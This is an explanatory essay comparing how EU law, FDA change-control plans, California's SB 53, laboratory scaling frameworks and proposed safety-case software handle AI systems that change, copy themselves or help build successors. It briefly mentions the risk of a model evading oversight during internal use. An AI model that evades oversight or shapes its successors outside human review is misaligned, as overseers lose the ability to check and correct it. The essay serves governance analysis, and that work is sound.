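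Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

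### Medical devices with approved plans for change

The closest existing case of approving a set of changes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a device together with a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

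1. A description of the modifications, such as retraining the software on images from additional scanners.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, both individually and together.

If a new version falls within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission to the FDA. The description corresponds to the list $T$, and the protocol is a gate. The third part addresses the problem in the toy system, where two changes were safe separately but not in sequence. The manufacturer must argue, but need not prove, that the combination is safe, so the result depends on how good the tests are.

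An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications. The regulation for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also specify the measurements and acceptance criteria for changes within its scope.

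US law limits one way small changes to medical devices could add up. Makers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the maker must use the version that the FDA authorised before those changes for the comparison. Drift can still occur over several generations, because each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next.

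Such plans suit devices because a device has a narrow purpose and a measurable result, such as whether cardiologists can use the images. A general-purpose agent has no comparably short list of results to check. The plans also cover only changes to the device itself, not other systems it might build.

### California's reports on modified models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not approval. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications.

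Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so each large developer sets its own threshold. The law generally does not cover a customer who fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the customer uses far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

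SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the European guidelines. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A model that helps build its successor is being used internally, so the assessments should cover it, although the law sets no separate test for the successor.

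### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for deciding when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second trigger was there because many small changes can matter as much as one large one. A February 2026 revision put more weight on risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months.

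OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents used only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model may need a new examination even if its weights stay the same, for example when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it. An update or a distilled model also needs one if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

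Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on repeated tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Once a model reaches that level, the company reviews a safety case before external release. If the model could greatly speed up or automate AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

All three companies set thresholds for models that could help build successors:

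| Company | A threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

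OpenAI has a higher threshold for fully automated self-improvement. All of these thresholds measure the builder's ability. Passing one leads to stronger safeguards around the builder but does not require evidence that everything it helps to build will be safe. Each generation gets its own evaluation, and with it another snapshot certificate.

All three companies have also rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI's allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be commercially realistic, but a trajectory guarantee needs a specification that stays fixed while the models change.

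### A wait before the next generation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal rule that a laboratory with a much stronger new model should wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build its successor. His plan would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

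A wait would give evaluators time to examine the builder before its work shapes a successor, which would shorten the uncertified interval at an important point. The delay would help only if the laboratory had to act on their findings. Its value also depends heavily on how "much stronger" is defined. If it meant a gain of 50% on some agreed scale, four successive gains of 20% would double a model's capability without triggering a wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would close this loophole, much as Anthropic's compute trigger compared each model with the last one assessed.

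David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests. His charge is a fair reason to ask who would write the rule and whom it would burden, but it does not settle whether waiting would make successors safer. Another difficulty is that developers in countries without the rule could continue without waiting.

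### Safety cases that change with the system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers traditionally write it by hand for one version of the system. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao proposes having software update the safety case whenever a component changes.

Each safety claim in Zhao's design is a record with six parts: the property, a description, the method of measurement, the result, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim applies. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the tested file. Altering the file almost certainly changes the hash, which helps distinguish an altered model from the one that passed the test. Rules determine what evidence carries over to the altered model. A gate blocks a release if the resulting claims do not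 meet the developer's policy.

Some claims have to change form. For example, certifying that a training dataset contains no personal information does not directly establish how well a model trained on it will protect privacy. Zhao replaces the yes-or-no claim about the data with a score for the model, based on new tests of whether attackers can identify its training examples.

Zhao suggests a cautious rule that gives a combined system the lowest score among its models. If one model scores 0.8 for robustness and another scores 0.6, a system in which they vote receives 0.6. But a combined system can do worse than every model in it. Suppose three models each answer six of ten questions correctly. All three are right on the same four questions, and only one is right on each of the other six. If the two wrong models give the same answer each time, they outvote the right one, and the majority is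 right on just four questions. Software can apply such a rule consistently, but someone still has to prove the rule or test the combined system.

### Copies, merges and successors

The regimes differ most in how they treat changes that produce more than a new version of the same product:

| Regime | Later states covered | Copying | Merging | Building successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Changes planned and assessed in advance | Identical units covered, with no limit on their number | No special rule | A new system needs its own assessment |
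| EU, general-purpose models | No approval, but duties follow the provider's later versions | No limit on number | Provider's own merges covered; other companies' merges mostly escape | Reporting only, under the voluntary code |
| FDA change plans | Listed changes that pass agreed tests | Identical units covered | Only if the plan lists it | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | No approval; substantial modifications need a new report | No limit on number | Depends on the developer's definition of "substantial" | Covered only as a risk of internal use |
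| Laboratory frameworks | Changes too small to trigger a new evaluation | No fixed limit on number | No general rule | Thresholds for the builder, but no guarantee for what it builds |

Product law reasonably covers identical units together, because if one heart scanner is safe, a second one in another hospital is normally safe too. This reasoning fails for populations of agents that share a bank account or a review team. None of these regimes requires the conservation rule that Zhu and Wang propose for such populations.

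### The practical case for approving one version

Approving one version at a time lets an evaluator test the existing version without needing a theory of what fine-tuning might do to it. If the law instead required a trajectory guarantee for a general-purpose language model, probably no developer could supply one, except for narrow properties enforced by software outside the model. The requirement would then effectively ban releasing such models or changing them.

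An assessed version also provides a baseline for later decisions. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems often lack one, which makes it hard to judge whether a company has changed a system's purpose. A baseline also makes it easier to hold a company responsible for what happens when it takes an approved system outside its approved limits.

These advantages are greatest when changes are rare. A manufacturer that updates a device twice a year can have each unplanned change reviewed. Zhao points out that a certification process that takes several years cannot keep up with developers who release new models every week. An agent that rewrites its memory after every task changes even faster.
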